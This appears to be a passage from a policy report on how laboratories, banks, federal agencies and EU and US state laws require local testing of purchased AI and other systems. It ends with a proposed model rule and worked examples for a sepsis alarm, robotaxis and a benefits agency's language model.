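The regulation leaves the laboratory to decide how many samples to test and how close the results must be to pass. *Verification policies in Croatian medical biochemistry laboratories* reports a survey of laboratory managers in Croatia, where many laboratories find this hard. Of the 59 laboratories that described their methods, 18 had difficulty setting a pass mark. Another 14 had no verification procedure. Laboratories typically used about 20 samples to compare a new machine with another. Most took their normal values from outside sources, so many may be skipping the part of the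 check that depends most on local patients.

American laboratories have a strong reason to comply with CLIA, the 1988 law behind the federal certification scheme, because with a few exceptions they need a valid certificate to test human samples (Federal Register, *Medicare, Medicaid, and CLIA Programs; Laboratory Requirements Relating to Quality Systems*, 2003). The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the scheme, relies on on-site inspections every two years (CMS, *Supporting Statement for the Information Collection Requirements (ICR)*). Since June 2025, CMS has released inspectors' findings within 14 days of the laboratory receiving them, whereas it previously held them for up to 90 days (MLO, *Recent CLIA updates*, 2025). CMS's *2025 laboratory registry* (2025) also names laboratories that the government has excluded from Medicare or Medicaid and gives the reasons.

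CMS's *Top 10 Deficiencies in the Nation* shows that in 2021 inspectors still cited 610 laboratories, about 16%, for not demonstrating that they could match the manufacturer's performance. The rate may have been unusually high because many laboratories were adding COVID-19 tests that year. A citation means that the laboratory had not proved its machine worked, not that the machine gave wrong results. Knowing what the rule achieves would also require the number of faulty machines that laboratories caught and fixed during the check, which the citations don't include.

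A separate requirement, proficiency testing, checks a laboratory's results, so a laboratory could have complete records for a new analyser and still fail. Three times a year, an outside organiser sends the laboratory five samples for each test the scheme covers, without revealing what is in them, and the laboratory reports what it finds. In 2021, inspectors cited 875 laboratories (23%) for failing to take part successfully.

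The on-site check seems to cost little, though nobody has measured this well. CMS estimates that its laboratory rules take 15.8 million hours of record-keeping a year but lists no hours for this check. An earlier version of the estimate, CMS's *Supporting Statement for the Information Collection Requirements (ICR)* (2007), explains that manufacturers commonly do the work, or help a great deal, when a laboratory buys or leases a machine. That keeps costs down, but it also means that a company that benefits from a pass may run the test. The check is still better than a fact sheet because it is done on the laboratory's own machine.

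The check is also easy to do because laboratories can buy samples with known values, and about 20 may be enough to show that an analyser is badly set up. Testing a sepsis alarm is harder because the hospital has to find confirmed cases among its own patients, and it needs many more than 20.

Only about 77,000 of the 334,000 laboratories in CMS's estimate perform tests that the verification rule covers. The others do simple tests that the law exempts, so laboratories have to verify only the tests where a mistake is more likely or more serious.

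CLIA does not explicitly cover AI, according to *Advancing laboratory medicine through consistent data and responsible oversight*, a position statement from ADLM, a society of laboratory professionals. A hospital can therefore feed results from its lactate analyser into a sepsis model that nobody there has tested, even though its laboratory must verify the analyser before reporting any results. ADLM also points out that two methods can give different numbers for the same substance even when each is accurate. A new analyser could pass every check and still cause errors in a model built on readings from the old one. ADLM wants Congress to bring AI under the laboratory rules and vendors to give laboratories the data they need to verify a model.

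### Banks

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, estimate losses and spot money laundering, and they buy many of these models from vendors. From 2011, American banks followed Federal Reserve guidance, SR 11-7, which called for them to validate their own use of vendor products as well as the models they had built. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it with a shorter text, SR 26-2. The table draws on *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick.

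| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant to | Banks with $1 billion or more in assets | Banks with over $30 billion |
| Who should validate | People separate from the developers, with detailed advice on reporting lines and pay | People independent enough to be objective; the organisation chart matters less |
| How to validate | Detailed methods, including checks of computer code | Broad principles |
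| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* still calls validation of vendor products important and says either the bank or an outside party can do it. It also makes the basic argument for local checks, that a similar model may present different risks at different banks. Even if a vendor withholds its code, data or methods, the guidance says a bank should learn how the model was designed and what data it used, then keep comparing its output with actual outcomes.

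If a vendor's model gives 1,000 of a bank's borrowers an average default risk of 3%, the bank should expect about 30 of them to default. If 60 do, the model is badly calibrated for that bank's customers, and the bank can adjust or replace it. The bank can make this comparison without the vendor's code.

The guidance generally calls for validation before a model's first use, but it allows exceptions for urgent business needs. A bank that uses a model before validation is complete should tell the people who rely on it about the model's limitations, and might restrict its use or monitor it more closely. If the vendor customises the model, the bank should document and evaluate the changes.

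None of this is compulsory, and the regulators say they will not criticize a bank for ignoring the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the letter that introduced the text, attributes the change to 15 years of experience and feedback from the industry. Orrick reports that examiners and banks had applied the old guidance more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks. The largest American banks hold most of the industry's assets, so the higher threshold excludes many banks but a much smaller share of lending.

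The exclusion of generative AI matters more for new products. The guidance covers a large bank's conventional credit score but not its mortgage assistant, even though a wrong answer about an interest rate could cost a customer a lot of money. The bank is supposed to decide for itself what controls the assistant needs. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other two regulators, announces plans for a request for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI and agents.

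Orrick credits the old guidance with getting banks to spend substantially on regular validation, documentation and staff. This is evidence of effort, but it doesn't show that banks made fewer bad decisions. Banks also have their own reason to test credit models, since they lose money when borrowers default. They have less reason to look for good borrowers whom the model wrongly turned down, because those people go elsewhere and the bank never sees whether they would have repaid.

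### American federal agencies

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the clearest American requirement to test purchased AI before using it. Its 2025 memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, whether or not a person makes the final decision. The memorandum does not cover national security systems.

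Before launch, an agency must run tests that reflect the results it expects in the real world. If it has no access to the model, code or data, it must test another way, and OMB suggests either running cases through the service or sending them to the vendor and asking for the results. For example, an agency that buys a tool to detect benefit fraud could use 500 old claims that its staff have already investigated and compare the tool's answers with their findings. If it sends the claims to the vendor, it should withhold those findings and do the scoring itself, so that the vendor doesn't assess its own product.

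This is in effect local validation, and it shows that a model's secrecy doesn't justify skipping tests. But OMB sets no minimum number of cases and no pass mark, and it doesn't say whether an agency with many sites must test at each one. The Department of Veterans Affairs runs about 170 medical centres, and a single test for the whole department could miss large differences between them, like those seen with Epic's first sepsis alarm.

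The memorandum also requires an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system.

The duty doesn't apply to small, short pilots. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or impede critical work, and the agency can decide that a use isn't high-impact. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver, and of each decision that a use on OMB's list of presumed high-impact purposes isn't high-impact.

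FedScoop reporters contacted 28 agencies after the deadline and compared their answers with the agencies' required public lists of AI uses. The table gives the main results from *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | What reporters found |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses; moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them |
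| Labor | Reported full compliance for its one high-impact use, and said it had paused or ended any that fell short |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its list showed monitoring plans and an independent review still unfinished |
| State | Met some requirements for two uses but listed no appeal process; retired a third |
| Energy | Reclassified two uses, both Microsoft Copilot products, as not high-impact |
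| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system; its one remaining high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health, Justice, Homeland Security | Posted no updated list and did not reply |

The deadline seems to have changed what some agencies do. Veterans Affairs, Labor and NASA reported withdrawing or pausing systems, though Veterans Affairs may only have reclassified some of its systems in the list. Veterans Affairs completed the fields for 90 systems, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. The completed fields show that it had a process, but not how many polyps the colonoscopy tool missed or whether anyone at the department would have rejected it for missing too many.

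Reclassification is harder to judge. An office assistant that drafts emails is probably not the main basis for decisions about anyone's rights, so the Energy Department may well have corrected a mistake. But it did not reply to FedScoop, and an agency that has just passed a deadline has an obvious incentive to reclassify a system if doing so removes every requirement.

The Department of Homeland Security's silence is more worrying than the Department of Energy's new labels. Homeland Security agents use an app, Mobile Fortify, to identify people from photographs, and a false match could lead them to detain the wrong person. The department couldn't tell from a test on good photographs how well the app works on a picture taken on a street at night.

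Agencies did worse under earlier federal AI policies. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, cites a 2023 study in which researchers could verify fewer than 40% of the actions those policies required. Nearly half of agencies had not published the required list of their AI uses. Langevin expects results to remain uneven because the memorandum leaves each agency to design its own process. Some chief AI officers have technical staff, while others do the job alongside unrelated work.

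### The European Union and two American states

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 places duties on deployers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or set credit scores. A deployer must follow the vendor's instructions and have competent people oversee the system. It must also monitor the system and, if the system appears dangerous, stop using it and tell the vendor and the authorities. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose.

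A deployer could do all of this without comparing the system's output with the right answer. Good input data don't remove the need for this comparison, because the same inputs can correspond to different outcomes in different places. Monitoring may expose a problem, but only after the system has started to affect people.

Public bodies and some companies, including those that score people for credit, must also assess an AI system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. They must describe who could be harmed, how, and what they would do about it. The Act does not require them to measure an error rate, and in similar cases they may rely on an assessment the vendor has already made.

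The Act makes vendors responsible for measuring accuracy. They must state the accuracy that users can expect, and their data must take account of the places and circumstances in which the system is meant to work. That should improve the evidence a buyer receives, but vendors still can't test on records that the buyer hasn't shared.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. So there is no record yet of what they achieve.

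Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required deployers to assess high-risk systems every year, including the measures they used to judge performance. Lawmakers postponed it, then replaced it in 2026 with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. Under the new law, a company that uses an automated system to help decide on a job, a loan or a home will have to tell people about it, explain unfavourable decisions, and give them a chance to correct wrong data and get a human review.

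Those rights help the person concerned, and a careful company could learn from the reviews. If human reviewers overturn 40 of the 100 refusals they check, something is wrong with the system. But many people who are wrongly refused never ask for a review, and nobody appeals against a wrong approval, so the company can't tell from the overturned cases how accurate the system is.

A California law in force since 2025 requires health insurers to periodically review the performance of any AI tool they use to help decide whether a treatment is medically necessary, and to revise the tool to make it more accurate. Unlike the laboratory rule, the law doesn't require insurers to test the tool before first using it, or specify what to measure.

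### What seems to make a duty effective

| Who must act | Does the rule name what to measure? | Who outside the project checks? | What happens if they don't comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical laboratories | Yes | Inspectors, every two years | They can lose the right to test patients' samples |
| Large banks | In general terms | Bank examiners | Nothing, unless the result is unsafe or illegal |
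| Federal agencies | No, the agency chooses | A colleague; OMB can ask for records | They must stop using the system |
| EU deployers of high-risk AI | No accuracy test | National authorities, once the duties start | A fine |
| Colorado deployers | No accuracy test | The state attorney general, from 2027 | A penalty |

As written, the federal memorandum is as strict as the laboratory rule, since an agency that doesn't comply has to switch the system off. But an agency classifies its own systems, tests them, reviews the tests and grants its own waivers. FedScoop reported no penalty for the five departments that posted nothing. A laboratory is checked by an outside inspector, and it can't continue as before by reclassifying its analyser.

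The laboratory rule is also specific enough for inspectors to enforce. An inspector can ask for a machine's accuracy, precision and range and check whether the figures predate the first patient result. It would be much harder to fault an agency for a test that failed to reflect "expected real-world outcomes". California's robotaxi rule sets a minimum number of test miles but doesn't define a passing result. European medicine factories have more freedom than laboratories to reuse a supplier's tests, but they must justify doing so to inspectors.

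Workload probably matters too. Laboratories accept the rule partly because the check is small, the manufacturer helps and the simplest tests are exempt. If a law made every hospital label 2,000 charts for every AI tool, many would look for a way to classify the tool as something the law didn't cover. The Joint Commission's guidance for hospitals avoids that problem by being voluntary, and most hospitals that use predictive models report testing them for accuracy anyway. But those reports come from a questionnaire, and laboratories might also score above 84% if CMS simply asked them.

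The case for a binding rule is weakest where the deployer bears the losses from its own mistakes. A bank that uses a poor credit model loses money within a few years, so relaxing SR 11-7 may do less damage than the change in wording suggests. Federal agencies have the most room to exempt themselves from required checks, yet when a benefits agency wrongly flags an applicant for fraud, the applicant bears most of the loss and the agency may never learn of the error.

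We can't tell from these comparisons which feature makes a rule effective, because laboratories differ from banks and agencies in many other ways. But they do give some reason to distrust records that can exist without anyone knowing how often the system is wrong, such as a bank's validation files, completed fields in a federal list, or a rights assessment borrowed from a vendor. Proficiency testing is much harder to satisfy with paperwork, because the laboratory has to get the answer right and someone else has the answer key.

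## How could a general AI policy require local checks?

The American laboratory rule can specify what to measure because a blood analyser does one well-defined job. A general AI policy would have to cover sepsis alarms, robotaxis and mortgage assistants, so it can't set a pass mark for each. It can still specify when a deployer has to check, how thoroughly, and what the vendor must do to make the check possible. Regulators in each field can then set the numerical requirements.

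### When a deployer should have to check

The harm a mistake could do is a good starting point for deciding which systems need local checks, and OMB already uses it for federal agencies. OMB is right to include systems that only advise a person, because a caseworker with 60 files to finish in a day has little time to question the software's output.

A policy should also consider how far the deployer's setting lies outside the operating envelope. If severity alone triggered local checks, the fiftieth hospital to buy an alarm would face as much work as the first, even if its patients and equipment closely resembled those in earlier tests.

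A check can also go out of date. OMB tells agencies to plan for reassessment after "significant modifications", which leaves room to argue about what is significant. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, propose more precise triggers for vendors of general-purpose models:

- If an update moves test scores or refusals past a set threshold, or adds a dangerous ability, the vendor repeats its full safety evaluation.
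- If the model's answers to a large fixed set of prompts drift past a threshold, the vendor updates its documentation.
- If the vendor changes something around the model, such as its standing instructions, filters or tools, it discloses the change within a set time.

The trigger for changes around the model is the most useful to a deployer because nobody has to judge whether the change matters. The other two depend on test scores, and Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that a vendor could tune its model to the tests while the model's behaviour changes elsewhere.

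None of these triggers would have helped the Scottish breast-screening service, where the update came from the maker of the mammography machines. The deployer therefore needs its own trigger for changes in connected equipment, and another for new uses, such as extending an adult sepsis alarm to children.

### How thorough the check should be

The table combines severity with distance from the vendor's tests.

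| | Setting matches the vendor's tests | One known difference | Many or unknown differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes are easy to fix | Installation check | Installation check and a review of some results | Small trial |
| Mistakes could do serious harm | Installation check, local threshold and monitoring | Test of that difference, or no use in those conditions | Local validation, then a staged launch |

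Youssef and colleagues would go further and require local validation before every deployment. That is reasonable for a large hospital buying a product whose results vary widely. A small hospital would often learn more by spending the same money on a shared study.

The table doesn't include repeating the vendor's own test. Repeating it would show whether the original claim was true, which matters for a product like Workado's AI-writing detector. But the answer is the same for every customer, so a shared laboratory or large buyer should repeat the test once and publish the result.

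A staged launch protects people only if the deployer decides beforehand what results would end it. Without a written limit, people who have spent a year buying the system can always decide to wait for more data. Suppose a hospital expects 13% of alarms to be correct, as at Michigan, and agrees to switch the system off if fewer than four of the first 60 are correct. If the system performs as expected, the hospital has about a 4% chance of switching it off by mistake. If only 4% of alarms are correct, the chance of switching it off is about 78%. A ward with one alarm a day would have enough data to decide in two months.

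### Who should test, and who should pay

Vendors and public bodies disagree about who is responsible for safety. In the licence for the software it sells to businesses, NVIDIA (2026) says it hasn't tested or certified the software for critical uses, and makes the customer solely responsible for building in enough safety features. NACTO wants robotaxi companies to remain responsible for safe driving, and says cities shouldn't have to rebuild their streets to suit the cars.

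Some of the evidence supports each position. NVIDIA can't know what a customer will build with its software, and a city can't inspect a robotaxi's code. A policy should assign each task to whoever has the information it requires, and the vendor should remain responsible for faults in its product even after local testing.

OMB's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025), which covers how federal agencies buy AI, has a good arrangement for testing. An agency that evaluates a system independently must use test data that it has defined, that resemble real use as closely as possible, and that the vendor can't see. The vendor must give the agency enough access and time to do this. The agency may let the vendor run the test, but it must watch closely and get results detailed enough for someone to reproduce, if feasible.

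When the vendor is also the deployer, as with most robotaxis, there is no separate customer to keep the test data from the company. A public authority should then choose the local test conditions and see the full results, even if the company runs the tests.

The cost can be divided the same way. The vendor should pay for evidence that every customer uses, and the deployer for work that is useful only at its own site. But a vendor that hires its own tester may choose a lenient one, so it would be better to fund the shared evidence through a levy on sales, and a body independent of the vendors could choose the tester. If 2,000 hospitals buy a product and a shared study costs $1 million, a levy of $500 per hospital would cover it.

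Contracts should settle the remaining prices before the buyer depends on the product. *The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes that city contracts include a schedule for reapproving the system and prices for updates, audits and retraining. The contracts would also let the city pause the system or return to an earlier version under set conditions. NACTO wants cities to charge robotaxi companies fees that cover public costs, including the time spent training emergency crews.

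### What vendors would have to provide

A vendor should have to publish its system's operating envelope and the results for each test site as well as the average. A rural hospital could then see how an alarm performed at the hospitals most like it. The vendor already has these figures, so publishing them would take little work.

The customer also needs a way to test. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys products and services for much of the US government. The clause would let the government run its own tests on the live system at any time and require the contractor to supply tools for automating those tests. Before replacing a model, the contractor would have to make a reasonable effort to offer the old and new versions side by side for 30 days, or 15 days for a minor update.

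Thirty days is long enough for a useful local check. A hospital with 50 admissions a day and Michigan's sepsis rate would see about 60 sepsis cases in that time, and could score both versions on the same patients. Many of the projects in Singapore's testing pilot took two to four weeks, so 15 days would often be too short.

The draft's notice requirement was weaker. A contractor that identified a change weakening the model's safeguards would have seven days to report it, so customers might learn of the change only after it had taken effect.

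After industry objected, GSA published a narrower version in June 2026. It keeps the side-by-side access, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that contractors would not have to reveal source code, trade secrets or model weights (the numbers that determine a model's output). This limit is fair because a customer can test a system without them. GSA's official notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), invited comments until August, before any decision on a formal rule.

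Customers also need a way to confirm which version they have. Abraham and Bucknall studied nine companies that sell access to their own models and found that none let outsiders confirm that the model in use was the one in the published safety tests. The name "deepseek-chat", for example, covered ten documented releases over 19 months. The researchers could see only public information, and vendors may tell large customers more. But a better system is possible, since the hosting company Replicate labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, which lets customers confirm that the model hasn't changed.

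Finally, vendors shouldn't be able to stop customers from testing or from publishing the results. With some exceptions, NVIDIA's licence forbids customers to share performance results with third parties without its written permission. A hospital under such a term could find a serious fault and be unable to warn other hospitals. OMB's purchasing memo prohibits contract terms that stop agencies from disclosing test results internally, but that doesn't help anyone outside government.

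Abraham and Bucknall count six of their nine companies as restricting benchmarking, but only Cohere does so explicitly. The other five broadly ban using their services to compete with them, which would probably not affect a hospital or bank testing its own application. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing, possibly only for testers with no commercial purpose. That condition would exclude a bank testing its mortgage assistant, so the protection should cover every customer.

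### Which instrument to use

| Instrument | Where it is most useful | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Duty in law | Setting the same minimum for all vendors and deployers | Regulators need staff who can recognise a bad test |
| Permit | A few large deployers that put the public at risk | It can cause delay, or become a veto for unrelated reasons |
| Purchasing condition | Governments and other large buyers | Small buyers have little power to negotiate |
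| Accreditation | Fields such as health care, where customers already depend on it | Inspectors may check policies instead of results |
| Liability | Injuries that victims notice and can trace | It acts only after the harm |
| Insurance | Frequent, costly accidents such as crashes | Insurers have no reason to count harms nobody claims for |

Liability and insurance work better for robotaxis than for software used in benefits decisions. A person hit by a car knows it, and an insurer with enough claims can charge a company more if its crash rate rises in a new city. Someone wrongly refused a benefit may never learn that software played a part.

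Contracts favour buyers with bargaining power. Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* (2026) explains that AI contracts have mostly followed those for online software, in which the vendor caps its liability and the customer is responsible for how it uses the tool. Sophisticated buyers now push for performance warranties and audit rights. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) recommends that contracts also cover test information and notice of important changes, but warns that a contract can't override the roles the Act assigns. A small hospital is unlikely to win such terms alone, so the law should set the vendor's basic duties.

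The best approach is probably a law that sets those duties and a minimum check for deployers, with permits required only where the vendor is also the deployer and the public bears the risk. Government purchasing requirements can take effect sooner than a law. Once a vendor has built side-by-side testing for federal agencies, it can offer the same testing to other customers cheaply.

A national law would also reduce the risk of a patchwork of local rules, which Waymo raised when San Diego's transit agency asked for a say. Langevin points out that agencies need to look for different harms, but that letting each design its own procedure produces uneven protection. Cities and hospitals could likewise use one national form to report different local hazards.

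### A short model rule

A law along these lines could fit on a page:

> 1. This rule covers any AI system whose mistakes could kill or seriously injure people, or wrongly deprive them of their liberty, income, home, job or public services, even if a person makes the final decision.
> 2. Before using the system, the deployer lists how its setting differs from the vendor's tests and checks that the system works with its own equipment, records and staff.
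> 3. If a difference could make serious mistakes more common, the deployer tests the system on its own cases or doesn't use it in those conditions. A deployer with too few cases joins a shared test, or starts small and stops at a limit set in advance.
> 4. The vendor publishes the conditions it tested and the results for each site. It gives customers the means to test the system, lets them publish the results, and gives them 30 days' notice of all changes except urgent fixes.
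> 5. The deployer repeats steps 2 and 3 after any change in the system, its use or its surroundings that could affect the results.
> 6. The deployer reports how many cases it tested and how many mistakes it found. The regulator publishes these figures and repeats some of the tests. If the vendor is also the deployer, a public authority chooses which local conditions to test.

### A small rural hospital buys a sepsis alarm

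Suppose the hospital sees 1,000 patients a year, of whom 20 have sepsis. Missed sepsis can kill, so the rule applies. But the second version of Epic's sepsis model ranked patients by risk about as well at small rural hospitals near Boston as at academic ones. If the new hospital has similar patients and records, it has little reason to measure accuracy again.

The rule then requires only a few days' work. The hospital checks the data feed and runs the alarm on last year's records to count how often it would have sounded. At Michigan's rate, it would have sounded about 190 times, or once every two days. The hospital also checks who would respond at three in the morning, when there may be no doctor in the building.

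The rule works badly if the hospital differs in a way nobody has studied. For example, it might send its sickest patients to a larger hospital within hours, so that their diagnoses are recorded there instead. The hospital could learn little from its own 20 cases, because an alarm that caught only 40% of cases instead of the expected 60% would still catch at least half of those 20 about a quarter of the time. It needs a shared test with similar hospitals. If nobody organises one, it can only start small with a weak stopping rule or not use the alarm.

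### A robotaxi company enters a snowy city

A self-driving car company expanding from Phoenix to Denver could start service in summer based on its record on dry roads. Because a skidding car can kill, the rule requires the company to test its cars in snow or keep them off snowy roads.

Fifty supervised cars driving 100 miles a day would need 20 snowy days to cover 100,000 miles. At the average human rate of 2.8 injury crashes per million miles, people would have only about a one-in-four chance of an injury crash over that distance, so a winter without one would prove little. The city's test should count more frequent events, such as sliding past a stop line. On an icy track, 300 stops in a row without a slide would put the failure rate below about 1% under those conditions.

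If the company instead promises to avoid snow, it has to get its cars off the roads before the roads freeze. A sudden storm could catch 200 of them with passengers on board. The authority could order a drill to test how quickly the company can get its cars off the streets, but only if someone at the authority thinks of it. The rule also can't establish whether the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers do.

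### A benefits agency uses a language model

Suppose an agency uses a language model to summarise disability claims for the staff who decide them. If a summary leaves out a diagnosis, someone could lose their income, so the rule applies. No vendor has tested its model on this agency's forms and policies, so the agency has to test it on its own cases.

The agency could build a test from 400 past claims, much as the bank would for its mortgage assistant. Repeating the test is the bigger burden, because a model that changed as often as deepseek-chat would need about six tests a year, or 300 to 600 hours at 50 to 100 hours each. Later tests should take less time, because the agency can reuse the claims and automate some of the scoring.

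The rule fails if the vendor changes the model without notice. The agency can partly protect itself by running the same 50 claims every week and comparing the results. It should also read the full file for some live claims, because a caseworker who sees only the summary can't tell what it leaves out. If the agency treats its past decisions as the correct answers, a model that repeats the staff's old mistakes will score well.

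### The main objections

Deployers may treat the rule as a box-ticking exercise. The rule makes this harder by requiring them to report how many mistakes they found, not just that they ran tests. The regulator can also send some deployers test cases and withhold the answers, as organisers of proficiency tests do for laboratories. This works for summaries and scans, but a regulator can't send a robotaxi company real driving conditions such as a snowstorm.

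Relabelling is a harder problem. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of government suppliers, wants GSA's clause to cover only core uses, in which AI makes decisions or directly produces what the government is paying for. That would exclude "supporting" uses, which could include the agency's summaries. GSA's June draft exempts models that are "incidental" to a purchase but, as Crowell & Moring point out, doesn't define the word.

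The industry has a fair point that nobody should have to validate a spelling checker, but the agency can test whether a tool is that minor. It could give staff 50 old claims, some with a key fact removed from the summary, and see whether their decisions change. If the decisions often change, staff are relying on the summary, and the tool isn't minor even if the agency classifies it that way.

The rule could also move responsibility from wealthy vendors to deployers that can't afford the checks. Langevin warns that agencies with few resources, including some whose tools most affect poor people, may struggle to build safeguards. Vendor duties and shared tests reduce this burden, though small deployers would still need public money for staff. Some vendors are small too. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, says GSA's vendor duties are unworkable for developers of open-weight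 models, which anyone can download and run. For these models, the company that hosts the model or builds the application should take on the vendor's duties, because it controls what the customer receives.

Local authorities might use tests to keep out a service they dislike for other reasons, such as competition with taxi drivers. Under the rule, they can choose conditions to test but can't refuse a company that passes. The state should also set a deadline and require written reasons for each test. Cities without formal powers may look for other leverage. NACTO advises them to use their control over land, including sites for charging depots, to obtain data on crashes and miles driven. A legal right to that data would give them less reason to use land as leverage.

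Small tests can give false assurance. A manager who sees that an alarm caught 70% of sepsis cases may stop looking for problems, even if the test included only 20 cases. The regulator's form should show the margin of error beside the result, and a hospital with so few cases should also rely on evidence from similar hospitals.
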